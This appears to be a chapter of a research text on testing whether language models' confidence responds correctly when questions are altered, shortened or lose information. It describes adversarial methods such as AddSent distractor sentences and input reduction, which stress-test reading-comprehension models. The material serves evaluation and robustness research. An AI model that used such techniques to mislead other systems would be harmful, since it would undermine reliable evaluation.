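In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) use the term "invariance test" for a test in which the edit should leave the answer unchanged. They took the idea from software engineering. The test needs no answer key, because the tester compares the model's outputs before and after the edit. In one of their tests, models judged whether two questions were duplicates. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed BERT's judgement on 18.2% of pairs. For RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, the figure was 12.0%.

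If editing a question makes a model less accurate, its confidence should fall by the same amount, and it should stay the same if accuracy does. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, added "really", "definitely" or "actually" to every question in five datasets. The F1 scores of BERT models fell by about 2 to 6 points, so a calibrated model would have become slightly less confident.

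The same reasoning applies to an experiment by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, who put warnings about possibly missing details in front of otherwise unchanged medical questions. Between no warning and the strongest warning, GPT-5's accuracy went from 0.83 to 0.84 and its average confidence from 0.81 to 0.80. The researchers treat steady confidence under such warnings as a failure to take in uncertainty. That seems too harsh for GPT-5, because the warnings did not make its answers less accurate. Mistral-7B was just as badly overconfident without the warnings as with them.

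### When the answer changes

When an edit changes the correct answer, confidence in the old answer should fall close to zero, and confidence in the new one should match the model's accuracy on questions of that kind. Suppose the correct answer changes from "Friday" to "Monday". One model follows the change and another answers "Friday" both times, but both give 0.95 confidence to every answer. A tester who records only the top confidence will get the same scores for both models, so the tester should also record how much probability the old answer keeps.

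Changing one small word can change a question's meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues paired questions such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" BERT classified these pairs as duplicates 98% of the time, and RoBERTa 34%.

A model's confidence can even rise when it should fall. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) searched through variations of a question for ones that changed its meaning but made the model give the same answer with a higher probability. They found such variations for models trained on SQuAD 2.0 and on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Because the search looks for the worst cases, it is evidence that the fault exists but not of how often ordinary users would encounter it.

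In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts make small edits to existing test items, usually changing the correct answer. A small edit leaves most of the wording in place, including any shortcut, so a model that relies on the shortcut will repeat its old answer. The experts wrote their edits without consulting a model, to avoid tailoring them to one model's weaknesses. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the original tests.

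Gardner and colleagues also measure consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. This is much stricter than accuracy, since a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each item right would get all the items in a set of four right only 41% of the time. They point out that these tests can reveal a failure but can't confirm that a model is sound, because nobody can write every possible edit.

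### When the answer can no longer be determined

A tester can score a question with missing information in two ways. One is to let the model say that the answer can't be determined and count that as correct, in which case high confidence in that response is right. The other is to keep the original answer as the key and have the model guess. The right confidence is then the probability that the guess is correct given what remains. Writing r for the remaining input, the best available guess deserves

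c(r) = max over a of P(a is correct | r).

A model that makes a worse guess deserves the lower probability of that guess.

With four options, c(r) is 0.25 only if the remaining input contains no information about which option is correct. Suppose the Ada question has the options Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. If the question is deleted but the passage is kept, the right confidence is about 0.5, because only two of the options appear in the passage.

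Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, trained a language model on each of three reading tests, leaving out the passages. Each question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models were right 57% of the time on RACE++, a set of English exam questions for students in China, 69% on CosmosQA and 52% on ReClor. The model trained on RACE++ also scored 54% on CosmosQA, so it had learned more than the quirks of one dataset.

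One exam question asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Anyone can rule out David without the passage, which raises the right confidence to a third. Liusie and colleagues describe this with the effective number of options:

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

P(a) is the probability the model assigns to option a. Three equally likely options give N = 3. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give N ≈ 2.6, and if they are calibrated, the right confidence is 0.7.

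Three graduate students also answered some of the RACE++ questions without the passages. They were right 92% of the time on the 100 questions with the fewest effective options, and 32% of the time on the 100 with the most. The right confidence after a deletion therefore varies widely between questions, and a constant confidence of 0.57 would match the average but be wrong for most questions.

The tester can easily measure the average target by running the model on the cut items and comparing its accuracy with its mean confidence. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) describes a document classifier whose mean confidence was 0.57 on documents that contained only irrelevant boilerplate. For two fine-tuned versions it was 0.67 and 0.83, close to their confidence on documents with evidence. On a sentiment question with three possible answers, the original version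 gave the same answer for 90.7% of these documents. If a model always gives the same answer, its accuracy is the share of items for which that answer is correct.

Questions with partial evidence deserve intermediate confidence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,721 questions about short videos for *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* and labelled each as answerable, guessable or unanswerable. The video doesn't show the answer to a guessable question, but a visible clue narrows down the possibilities. In one clip, a worker scrapes a patch of floor next to finished flooring, which suggests what will happen to the patch. Ten models gave an answer that fitted the clue on 77% of guessable questions, but they expressed uncertainty on only 1%.

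Deleting evidence in steps gives a finer test. HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses a version in which each question comes with eight paragraphs that include both, one or neither of the two needed. Confidence should fall at each step by as much as accuracy does.

### The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

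Rajpurkar and colleagues created SQuAD 2.0 by adding unanswerable questions to SQuAD. They showed crowdworkers a Wikipedia article and asked them to write up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The workers also saw questions from the original SQuAD, to encourage them to write in the same style. The researchers dropped the questions of anyone who had written 25 or fewer on an article, since many of them had misunderstood the task, which left 53,775 new questions.

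One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, later in the same sentence, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked for the treaty's name, which the paragraph never gives. A model that looks for a name near the matching words will probably answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act". About half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both models and people, exactly matched the plausible answer a worker had marked for that question.

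The researchers sorted 100 of the unanswerable questions by type.

| What makes the question unanswerable | Share |
|---|---|
| The paragraph simply doesn't say | 24% |
| A swapped name, number or date | 21% |
| An antonym | 20% |
| A phrase that excludes what the paragraph says | 15% |
| A negation added or removed | 9% |
| A condition that nothing in the paragraph meets | 4% |
| Nothing: the question is answerable after all | 7% |

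SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model checks that the passage supports an answer, rather than choosing the text that best matches the question. The best of the three systems Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 score of 66.3. People scored 89.5, and a program that never answers scored 48.9. The same systems did much better on unanswerable questions that a program produced by swapping words.

However, the workers introduced a shortcut of their own by using negation mostly in unanswerable questions. Sen and Saffari found that 85% of the training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable. When they negated every test question, the BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost never repeated its original answer, while models trained on four other datasets kept 48% to 94% of their original scores. The SQuAD model had probably learned to abstain when it saw one of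 these words, so this result doesn't show that it understood negation better than the others.

### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the question alone and added a sentence to the end of the passage. The sentence resembles an answer to the question but is about something else, so the correct answer stays the same. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

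1. A program alters the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
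4. Five crowdworkers correct the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer.

AddSent then tries every remaining version on the model and keeps the one that reduces its performance the most. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random. For the Ada passage, a suitable distractor would be "The invoice was reviewed on Tuesday."

These sentences test whether a model uses the words that distinguish the question from similar ones. A model that looks only for "reviewed" and a day of the week may choose Tuesday, while one that also uses "report" will stay with Friday. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that a model treats two different sentences as the same. A model with the opposite weakness, oversensitivity, changes its answer when the meaning has not changed.

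The average F1 score of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with AddSent and to about 47 with AddOneSent. In 96.6% of the failures the researchers analysed, the model took its answer from the added sentence. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 with AddSent but only to 89.2 with AddOneSent. Most of the human drop with AddSent comes from keeping the worst of up to five attempts, since even careful people make occasional mistakes. Calibration describes average behaviour, so AddOneSent, the random version, is the better choice for testing it.

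Some models that passed may also have relied partly on simple word matching rather than careful reading. When one model kept its correct answer, the question shared four consecutive words with the passage 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% when it failed.

A model retrained on distractors mostly learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used new fake answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes placing the distractors at random positions and varying the fake answers more widely.

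### Common faults

Some alterations leave the question answerable. About 7% of the "unanswerable" questions in SQuAD 2.0 can be answered, so a model with perfect judgement would be marked wrong on them. If it were 99% confident across all the "unanswerable" items, it would look overconfident by about 0.06. Deleting text by rule carries a similar risk. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *AbstentionBench*, cutting everything before the final question from mathematics and science problems.

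A model may still know the answer from training after the passage is removed. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) therefore sets different targets for facts the model knows and facts it doesn't. Under its targets, a model with no passage or an irrelevant one should still answer correctly if it knows the fact, and may abstain or be wrong otherwise. If the passage contradicts what the model learned, the model should follow the passage. The paper counts a fact as known if the model answers correctly without a passage, so lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can count as knowledge.

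The original answer key may also no longer fit an altered question. Sen and Saffari cut SQuAD 2.0 questions to their first word and then to nothing, without changing the key. The F1 score fell from 75.6 to 22.8 with one word but rose to 49.5 with none. They attribute the rise mainly to better performance on unanswerable questions. These make up half of the test, so a model that always abstained would score 50.1. With no question, abstaining is the right response to every item, but the old key marks it wrong on the answerable half.

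*LANTERN* (2026) avoids this problem when it replaces the correct option with "None of These", because "None of These" is then the correct answer. That answer is less open to dispute than the "Insufficient information" option that Tahermazandarani and colleagues used.

Altered text can also be so unnatural that the model reacts to its oddness rather than to the missing information. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer 73% of questions about a blank video, but only 40% of questions about an ordinary video that didn't show the answer. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 43% and 27%. A test with only blank videos would have made both models look more careful than they are.

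Faulty wording can also lower confidence by itself. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that models became about 2 to 11 percentage points more confident when researchers fixed errors in the text of difficult exam questions. In a sample from UNK-VQA, 35% of the unanswerable items were included because they were hard to understand. Low confidence on such items is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that a model notices when a clearly worded question has no answer.

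Tests are often small because altering questions carefully takes time. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), researchers changed single details to make 25 research queries unanswerable and spent about half an hour checking each one. With 25 items and an accuracy near 0.5, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.2, which is too wide to detect any but the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. With 1,000 items, it is about ±0.03. Gardner and colleagues found that, for many datasets, one person could produce 1,000 edited items in about a week.

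### Checks before and after running the model

People should answer the altered questions before any model does, without seeing the intended answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 human answers per question. If people still agree on an answer after a deletion, the question should be classed as answerable. If they disagree, the spread of their answers gives a rough idea of how much information remains, though a model may know more than they do.

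Each altered item should also stay paired with its original, because changes that cancel out don't show up in averages. *perturber* (2026), a tool that edits questions while keeping the options and answer key fixed, uses a separate language model to check that each edit preserves the meaning. On a set of science questions, one kind of edit barely changed any model's accuracy, yet about fifty of each model's answers changed.

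Pairing each question with its altered version also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose an edit to 1,000 questions turns 30 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the original and altered questions were instead two separate sets of 1,000, with accuracy near 80%, the standard error would be 1.8 points.

A random alteration of the same size serves as a control. Suppose a tester deletes "reviewed" from "When was the report reviewed?" to see whether a model responds to the missing verb. The tester can also delete one word at random from the original and keep the result if people still give the same answer, as with "When was report reviewed?" If confidence is 0.95 on the original, 0.85 on the control and 0.80 on the question without its verb, then 0.10 of the drop is a reaction to damaged text. The missing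 verb accounts for only the remaining 0.05, although it should have lowered confidence to about 0.5.

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing useful hints with placebo hints that contain no information. On a guessing task, one confidence score rose by 14.1 points after a useful hint but also rose 5.6 points after a placebo.

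## Shortening a question until the answer changes

Input reduction shortens a question by repeatedly deleting the word that seems to matter least to the model's confidence, for as long as the answer stays the same. The choice of word therefore depends on the model rather than on what a person considers important. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* and found that models often kept their answer, and most of their confidence, when only one or two words of the question were left.

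### The algorithm

Let x be the question, y the model's answer to it, and f(y | x) the probability the model gives that answer. Write x₋ᵢ for the question without its i-th word. The importance of that word is the drop in confidence when it is missing:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

If deleting a word lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.70, its importance is 0.20. If the confidence rises to 0.93, its importance is −0.03. The method then works as follows:

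1. Run the model on the full question and record its answer.
2. Calculate the importance of every remaining word.
3. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
4. If the answer is still the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, restore the last word and stop.

The method has to repeat step 2 because a word's importance depends on which other words remain. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement in a contest run by QuickBooks, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step but the least important after the method deleted "QuickBooks".

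Calculating importance directly takes one run of the model per word at every step, or more than 60 runs to cut an 11-word question to two words. Feng and colleagues used a cheaper approximation. The network represents each word as a vector eᵢ, and

g(xᵢ | x) ≈ eᵢ · ∂f(y | x) / ∂eᵢ

This estimates how much the confidence would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero, assuming the confidence changes linearly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimates for all the words. Feng and colleagues report that the approximation selected the same words as the direct calculation. It requires access to the network's internals, so a tester who can see only the output probabilities has to use the slower direct calculation.

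Always deleting the least important word may miss the shortest possible question, because deleting a different word might allow more deletions later. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several candidate deletions in parallel. With L words left, they considered deleting each of the max(1, min(5, L − 3)) least important words. This gives five candidates when eight or more words remain, falling to one when four or fewer remain.

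### The Broncos and Tesla questions

In one SQuAD passage about preparations for the Super Bowl, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model predicts the first and last words of the answer separately and returns the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. It answered "Stanford University" at every step as the question was shortened.

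| Question | First word | Last word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
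| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first deletion removed "Broncos", the only word that determines the answer. Without it, the question could be about either team, so the right confidence in Stanford is about 0.5, but the model's confidence rose slightly. It stayed at 0.80 or above through four more deletions and dropped only when "Where" was deleted. The model's confidence seems to have depended on the question asking for a place, but not on which team it was about.

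According to another passage, John Jacob Astor invested $100,000 in 1899 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, but Tesla used the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with confidence 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to "did", the model gave the same answer with confidence 0.91.

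An ordinary calibration test would not count this as a fault. The method stops before the answer changes, so if the tester keeps the original answer key, a model is exactly as accurate on the reduced questions as on the originals. In the Tesla example, the answer to "did" counts as correct, so 0.91 looks like a good confidence score.

A tester can shorten different questions to the same fragment. "When did Astor invest?", "How much did Astor invest?" and "What did Astor want Tesla to develop?" also contain "did". If a tester cut all four questions to that one word, the model would return the same answer each time with confidence 0.91, and it would be right for only one of them. To measure calibration on fragments, a tester therefore needs to know which other questions could have produced them, or at least how well people do with the same fragments.

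### Results on three tasks

Feng and colleagues tested one model on each of three tasks. For SQuAD, they used DrQA, a reading-comprehension system. For natural language inference, they used the SNLI dataset and shortened only the second sentence of each pair. The third task was VQA, a set of questions about images. All three models were small (DrQA has about 31.5 million parameters) and predate the widespread use of transformers, the network design behind current language models.

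The average reduced question had 2.27 words on SQuAD and 2.30 on VQA, and the average reduced SNLI sentence had 1.50. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI but rose on VQA. The VQA result is less surprising than the others because the same network had kept much of its accuracy on empty questions when Mudrakarta and colleagues tested it.

To test whether the remaining words justified the answers, the researchers took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowdworkers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. Workers also saw each original beside two short versions, one made by input reduction and one by deleting random words, and chose the version they preferred.

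| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred the reduced version to the random one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |
| SNLI, implied | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradicted | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |

The SQuAD scores are F1, and the others are percentages of correct answers. People scored much lower on the reduced SQuAD and VQA questions. On SQuAD, they hardly preferred the reduced questions to randomly shortened ones. On VQA, they modestly preferred the reduced questions, perhaps because a fragment such as "flower?" still makes some sense next to a picture of a flower.

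### Transformers and language models

In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) repeated the experiment on two early transformers, BERT and XLNet, and found the same effect in these larger, pretrained networks. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.54 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet. On five other datasets, the reduced questions averaged between 1.05 and 2.55 tokens. BERT was more confident on the reduced SQuAD question than on the original in 85% of cases. People scored 41.6 F1 on the questions reduced for BERT, against 91.2 on the originals.

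The shortened text sometimes still makes sense, as in most of the reduced examples discussed in *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019), which applied the method to BERT models that classify opinions in reviews. An opinion can be clear from a few words, such as "terrible service", but two words are rarely enough to identify one fact in a passage.

Researchers have also deleted words from the prompts of text-generating models for as long as the output stayed the same. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, did this with Wikipedia extracts that averaged 39 tokens. One model continued "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third" with "of which would come from the Treasury", and gave the same continuation when "the Government for" was deleted. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed 65.3% of the characters from prompts containing solved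 examples, and more on larger models. Deleting redundant examples is often harmless, so this result is weak evidence that models ignore parts of the prompt. Neither experiment measured confidence, so they replicate the deletions but not the finding about calibration.

### Why confidence stayed high

Feng and colleagues attribute their results to training. A question-answering model learns to give the right answer a high probability, and nearly all its training questions are well formed. It never sees a meaningless question paired with an instruction to be unsure, so nothing teaches it to lower its confidence when "Broncos" is missing.

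Another possible cause is training for too long. Guo and colleagues had found that, late in training, a network can reduce its loss by making its probabilities more extreme without becoming more accurate. If that were the whole explanation, earlier versions of the model should behave better. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the version of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data and got similar results, so stopping the training earlier would not have fixed the problem.

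Longpre and colleagues dispute that overconfidence is the cause. Other researchers had found pretrained transformers to be better calibrated than older networks, including on unfamiliar data, yet the transformers' reduced questions were just as short. This is good evidence against the idea that input reduction works only on badly calibrated models. It does not refute the explanation based on training, because the earlier calibration tests used real sentences, and a model can be calibrated on those without having learned anything about two-word fragments. If BERT had learned nothing about such fragments, one would expect the higher confidence it showed on 85% of the reduced questions.

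Longpre and colleagues also suggest that the remaining words contain useful information that people don't recognise. Models trained on other datasets did much better on the reduced questions than on random fragments of the same length, closing 46.6% of the gap between random fragments and full questions. The usefulness of the reduced questions is therefore not specific to one dataset. But a word can help several models find the most likely answer in a passage without identifying what someone asked, so the models may still be overconfident.

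Chance also plays a part. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that inputs with missing words are unlike anything in training, so a model's response to them depends partly on its random starting weights. Longpre and colleagues found that two copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed produced reduced questions with an average overlap of 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random fragments. About a third of the pairs were identical. Most of the effect is reproducible, but a tester should not read too much into a single fragment from a single model.

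If the cause is that models never learned to be unsure, a model trained with "unanswerable" as a possible answer should do better. Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tested one on photographs taken by blind people, many of which don't show what the question asks about. After Halbe removed about half the words of each question, starting with the least important, the model answered "unanswerable" 72% of the time, up from 58% on the full questions. This is only moderate support for the explanation, because "unanswerable" was already the model's most common response and the model might fall back on it when the input is strange.

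### How common such questions are

Input reduction looks for shortened questions that leave the model's answer unchanged, and at each step it favours the deletion that keeps confidence highest. Like the search by Welbl and colleagues, it shows that such questions exist but not how often people would write them. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the method chose fragments that preserved the model's answers. The model was therefore right on all 200 examples in each task. Fragments chosen to preserve one person's answers might also confuse other people.

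Cutting words at random avoids this selection. BERT had an F1 score of 87.74 on full SQuAD questions and, by construction, on their reduced versions. On random fragments of the same length, it scored 26.42, about the same as people, who scored 26.5 on a sample of such fragments. BERT therefore usually changed its answer when questions lost random words. Longpre and colleagues do not report its confidence in those answers, so their results don't show whether it was overconfident.

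In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) deleted the less important half of each text, whether or not this changed the model's answer. People judged 86% of a sample of the shortened texts meaningless. A RoBERTa model still gave its original answer for 69% to 83% of examples across five classification datasets, where guessing would match it for 33% to 50%. Its average confidence over nine ways of damaging the text, including this one, was 92% to 99%.

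On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, those numbers show that the model was probably overconfident. RoBERTa was wrong on 12.7% of the intact examples and kept 69.4% of its answers after the deletion. Even if every original error had become a correct answer, its accuracy could not have exceeded about 82%, while its average confidence on damaged text was about 95%. The overconfidence is therefore not limited to inputs selected by a search, at least for a classifier with three possible answers.

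The frequency also depends on the dataset. When Sen and Saffari cut each question to its first word, a model retained up to 68% of its normal F1 score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It retained up to 44% with no question at all.

Current language models show the same dependence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from pairs of sentences and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. The models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of that advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer shortcuts. Model size made little difference.

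Damaged text also pushed the models towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI items when the nouns were removed, compared with 52% when the sentences were intact. Input reduction will therefore succeed easily on any item where the original answer is the model's default. A tester should check for a default before concluding that the remaining words explain the answer.

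Current models lose accuracy when a fixed rule removes enough words from a question. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The filter first removed small words such as "the" and "of", then everything except nouns, verbs and numbers, and finally the verbs too. Accuracy fell as the cuts became deeper, in the worst cases to single digits. Some of the loss may come from damage to passages or answer options, because the filter worked on the whole user message. The study did not record confidence, so it can't show whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

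### Training a model to be unsure about reduced questions

Feng and colleagues used the reduced questions to correct the fault that had produced them. They ran input reduction on the whole training set and collected the shortest versions of every example, including ties. They then trained the existing model further to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum runs over the ordinary examples x and their correct answers y, and rewards the model for giving those answers a high probability. The second runs over the reduced examples x̃. H is the entropy of the model's answer distribution, which is largest when all answers are equally probable. The constant λ sets the weight of the second sum and was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. The researchers alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two of reduced ones. They argue that methods such as temperature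 scaling, which adjust all confidence scores together after training, would not correct overconfidence on particular inputs.

| | SQuAD | SNLI | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy before | 77.41 | 85.71 | 61.61 |
| Model accuracy after | 78.03 | 85.72 | 61.54 |
| Words in reduced version before | 2.27 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Words in reduced version after | 4.97 | 2.20 | 2.87 |

Accuracy on full questions barely changed, while the reduced SQuAD questions became more than twice as long. People also understood the reduced questions better, and their score rose from 31.72 to 51.61 on SQuAD and from 40.60 to 51.85 on VQA. The Tesla question now stopped at "spend Astor money on ?", which most readers could answer from the passage.

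As a control, the researchers trained models on questions cut at random to the same lengths. This did not improve accuracy or make the reduced questions longer. Training on short inputs was therefore not enough, and the training had to use the fragments that had kept the model's confidence high.

Maximum entropy is a crude target, however. Without "Broncos", the model should give about 0.5 to each of two places in the practice question, but the entropy term rewards it for spreading its probability over every possible answer. A model trained this way could become underconfident on short questions that people understand. The model's confidence on "spend Astor money on ?" was 0.52, compared with 0.78 on the full question before the extra training, although the missing words hardly matter. That is only one example, and longer reduced questions are not a measurement of calibration.

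Longpre and colleagues tried a similar penalty on BERT, mixing equal numbers of ordinary and reduced questions from the start of its question-answering training. The reduced questions again became longer and easier to understand, and people's F1 on them rose from 41.6 to 60.7. The model's average F1 fell by only 0.2 points on the training dataset's own test, but by 2.7 points across twelve other datasets, with a margin of error of 1.1. On Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, the model trained on SQuAD improved by 3.1 points, while the average over all six training datasets fell by 0.6. Making a model less certain about fragments did not, in general, improve its answers to unfamiliar questions. F1 does not measure confidence, so the penalty may still have improved calibration.

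## Choosing a confidence score and checking its response to missing information

Feng and colleagues could read a model's confidence from the probabilities inside the network. People testing a current language model often can't, so they ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. These scores measure different things, and one may fall when information is missing while another stays high.

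### Option, span and sequence probability

For multiple-choice questions, MaxProb is the highest probability the model gives to any option letter when it answers, divided by the total for all the option letters. Calculating it requires token probabilities, which companies provide for only some models. *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning about absurd versions of the real world, used OpenAI and Google models to study uncertainty because their token probabilities were available. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get token probabilities for GPT-5.

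*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the option probabilities of Anthropic's largest models at the time were well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options and the model answered with a letter. Replacing an option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. Most of these models had no instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU. Instruction tuning widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.13, and putting the question in a chat format added another 0.03.

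Dividing each answer letter's probability by the total for all the letters can make confidence look high when information is missing. Suppose a tester deletes the question, and the model gives a probability of 0.009 to the letter A, 0.001 to the other three letters together, and the remaining 0.99 to asking what the question is. After the division, A has a confidence of 0.9. A tester who also records the total before dividing, here 0.01, will see that the model gave almost all its probability to something other than an answer letter.

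In span extraction, any stretch of the passage could be the answer, so there are too many candidates to score them all. Jiang and colleagues kept the most probable first words that occur in the passage, extended each by up to about 20 tokens, and normalized over the most probable spans. This score can stay high even when the question is missing information, because the passage limits the candidates. If a passage contains only one date, that date may get nearly all the probability for any question that seems to ask for a date.

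For a free answer, the tester multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a sequence probability of only 0.60, so long answers look less certain than short ones. Many testers average the logarithms of the token probabilities to reduce this effect. Wording also affects the probability. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the right answer had a probability of 0.04 as "devoted" and 0.94 as "dedicated". *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how token probabilities mix uncertainty about what to answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

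A sequence probability can stay high when information is missing from the question because many tokens are easy to predict from the ones before them. For example, "University" is likely after "Stanford" whatever the question was. Token probabilities still contain some information about correctness. In *Absurd World*, they were often more spread out in wrong answers than in right ones.

### Asking the model about its answer

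Kadavath and colleagues introduced a score called P(True). The model answers the question, then receives a second prompt containing the question and its answer, and judges whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability it assigns to "True". This score was well calibrated when the prompt included solved examples and less so without them. It also separated right from wrong answers better when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts.

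P(True) also requires token probabilities, although a tester without them can ask the model to state the probability instead. P(True) may stay high when information is missing because the same model produces and evaluates the answer. A model that answered as if the question were about the Broncos will probably evaluate the answer the same way. Kadavath and colleagues noted that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible.

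They also trained models to predict P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The model estimates it from the question alone, before answering. Although they trained it on questions without supporting material, P(IK) rose when they added a source document that addressed the question. It also responded appropriately to hints for mathematics problems, including misleading ones. These results are promising for a score meant to respond to missing information, but P(IK) was poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires training the model.

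Confidence before answering and confidence after answering are estimates of different probabilities, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out. For a prompt x, written reasoning z and an answer ŷ, they are

before: P(correct | x)

after: P(correct | x, z, ŷ)

A confidence score that depends only on the question can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, and ordinary tests may not reveal this. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and scored every answer with its question's success rate. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.01, and a random right answer outscored a random wrong one 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

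Xia and colleagues then tested ten real scoring methods on eleven language models. Most methods gave similar scores when the prompt's format or the answer's wording changed, as they should. But their scores also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. If a model switches from "Friday" to "Monday" because a verb is missing, the score may hardly change.

Verbalized confidence, which the model states in its reply, is the most widely available score because it works with any model that produces text. It needs only one call. However, the number is generated text, so a model can learn to write "95" after most answers, whatever the input contains.

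### Agreement and response entropy

A tester can also put the same prompt to a model several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and see whether the answers vary. This again requires only text. If p_k is the share of the samples that give answer k, then

agreement = max over k of p_k

response entropy: H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Agreement depends only on the most common answer, while entropy, calculated here with natural logarithms, also depends on how the other answers are spread. Suppose a tester asks ten times when Ben reviewed the report, under two conditions.

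| Ten answers | Agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5, Monday 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Friday 6, Monday 1, Tuesday 1, Wednesday 1, Thursday 1 | 0.60 | 1.23 |

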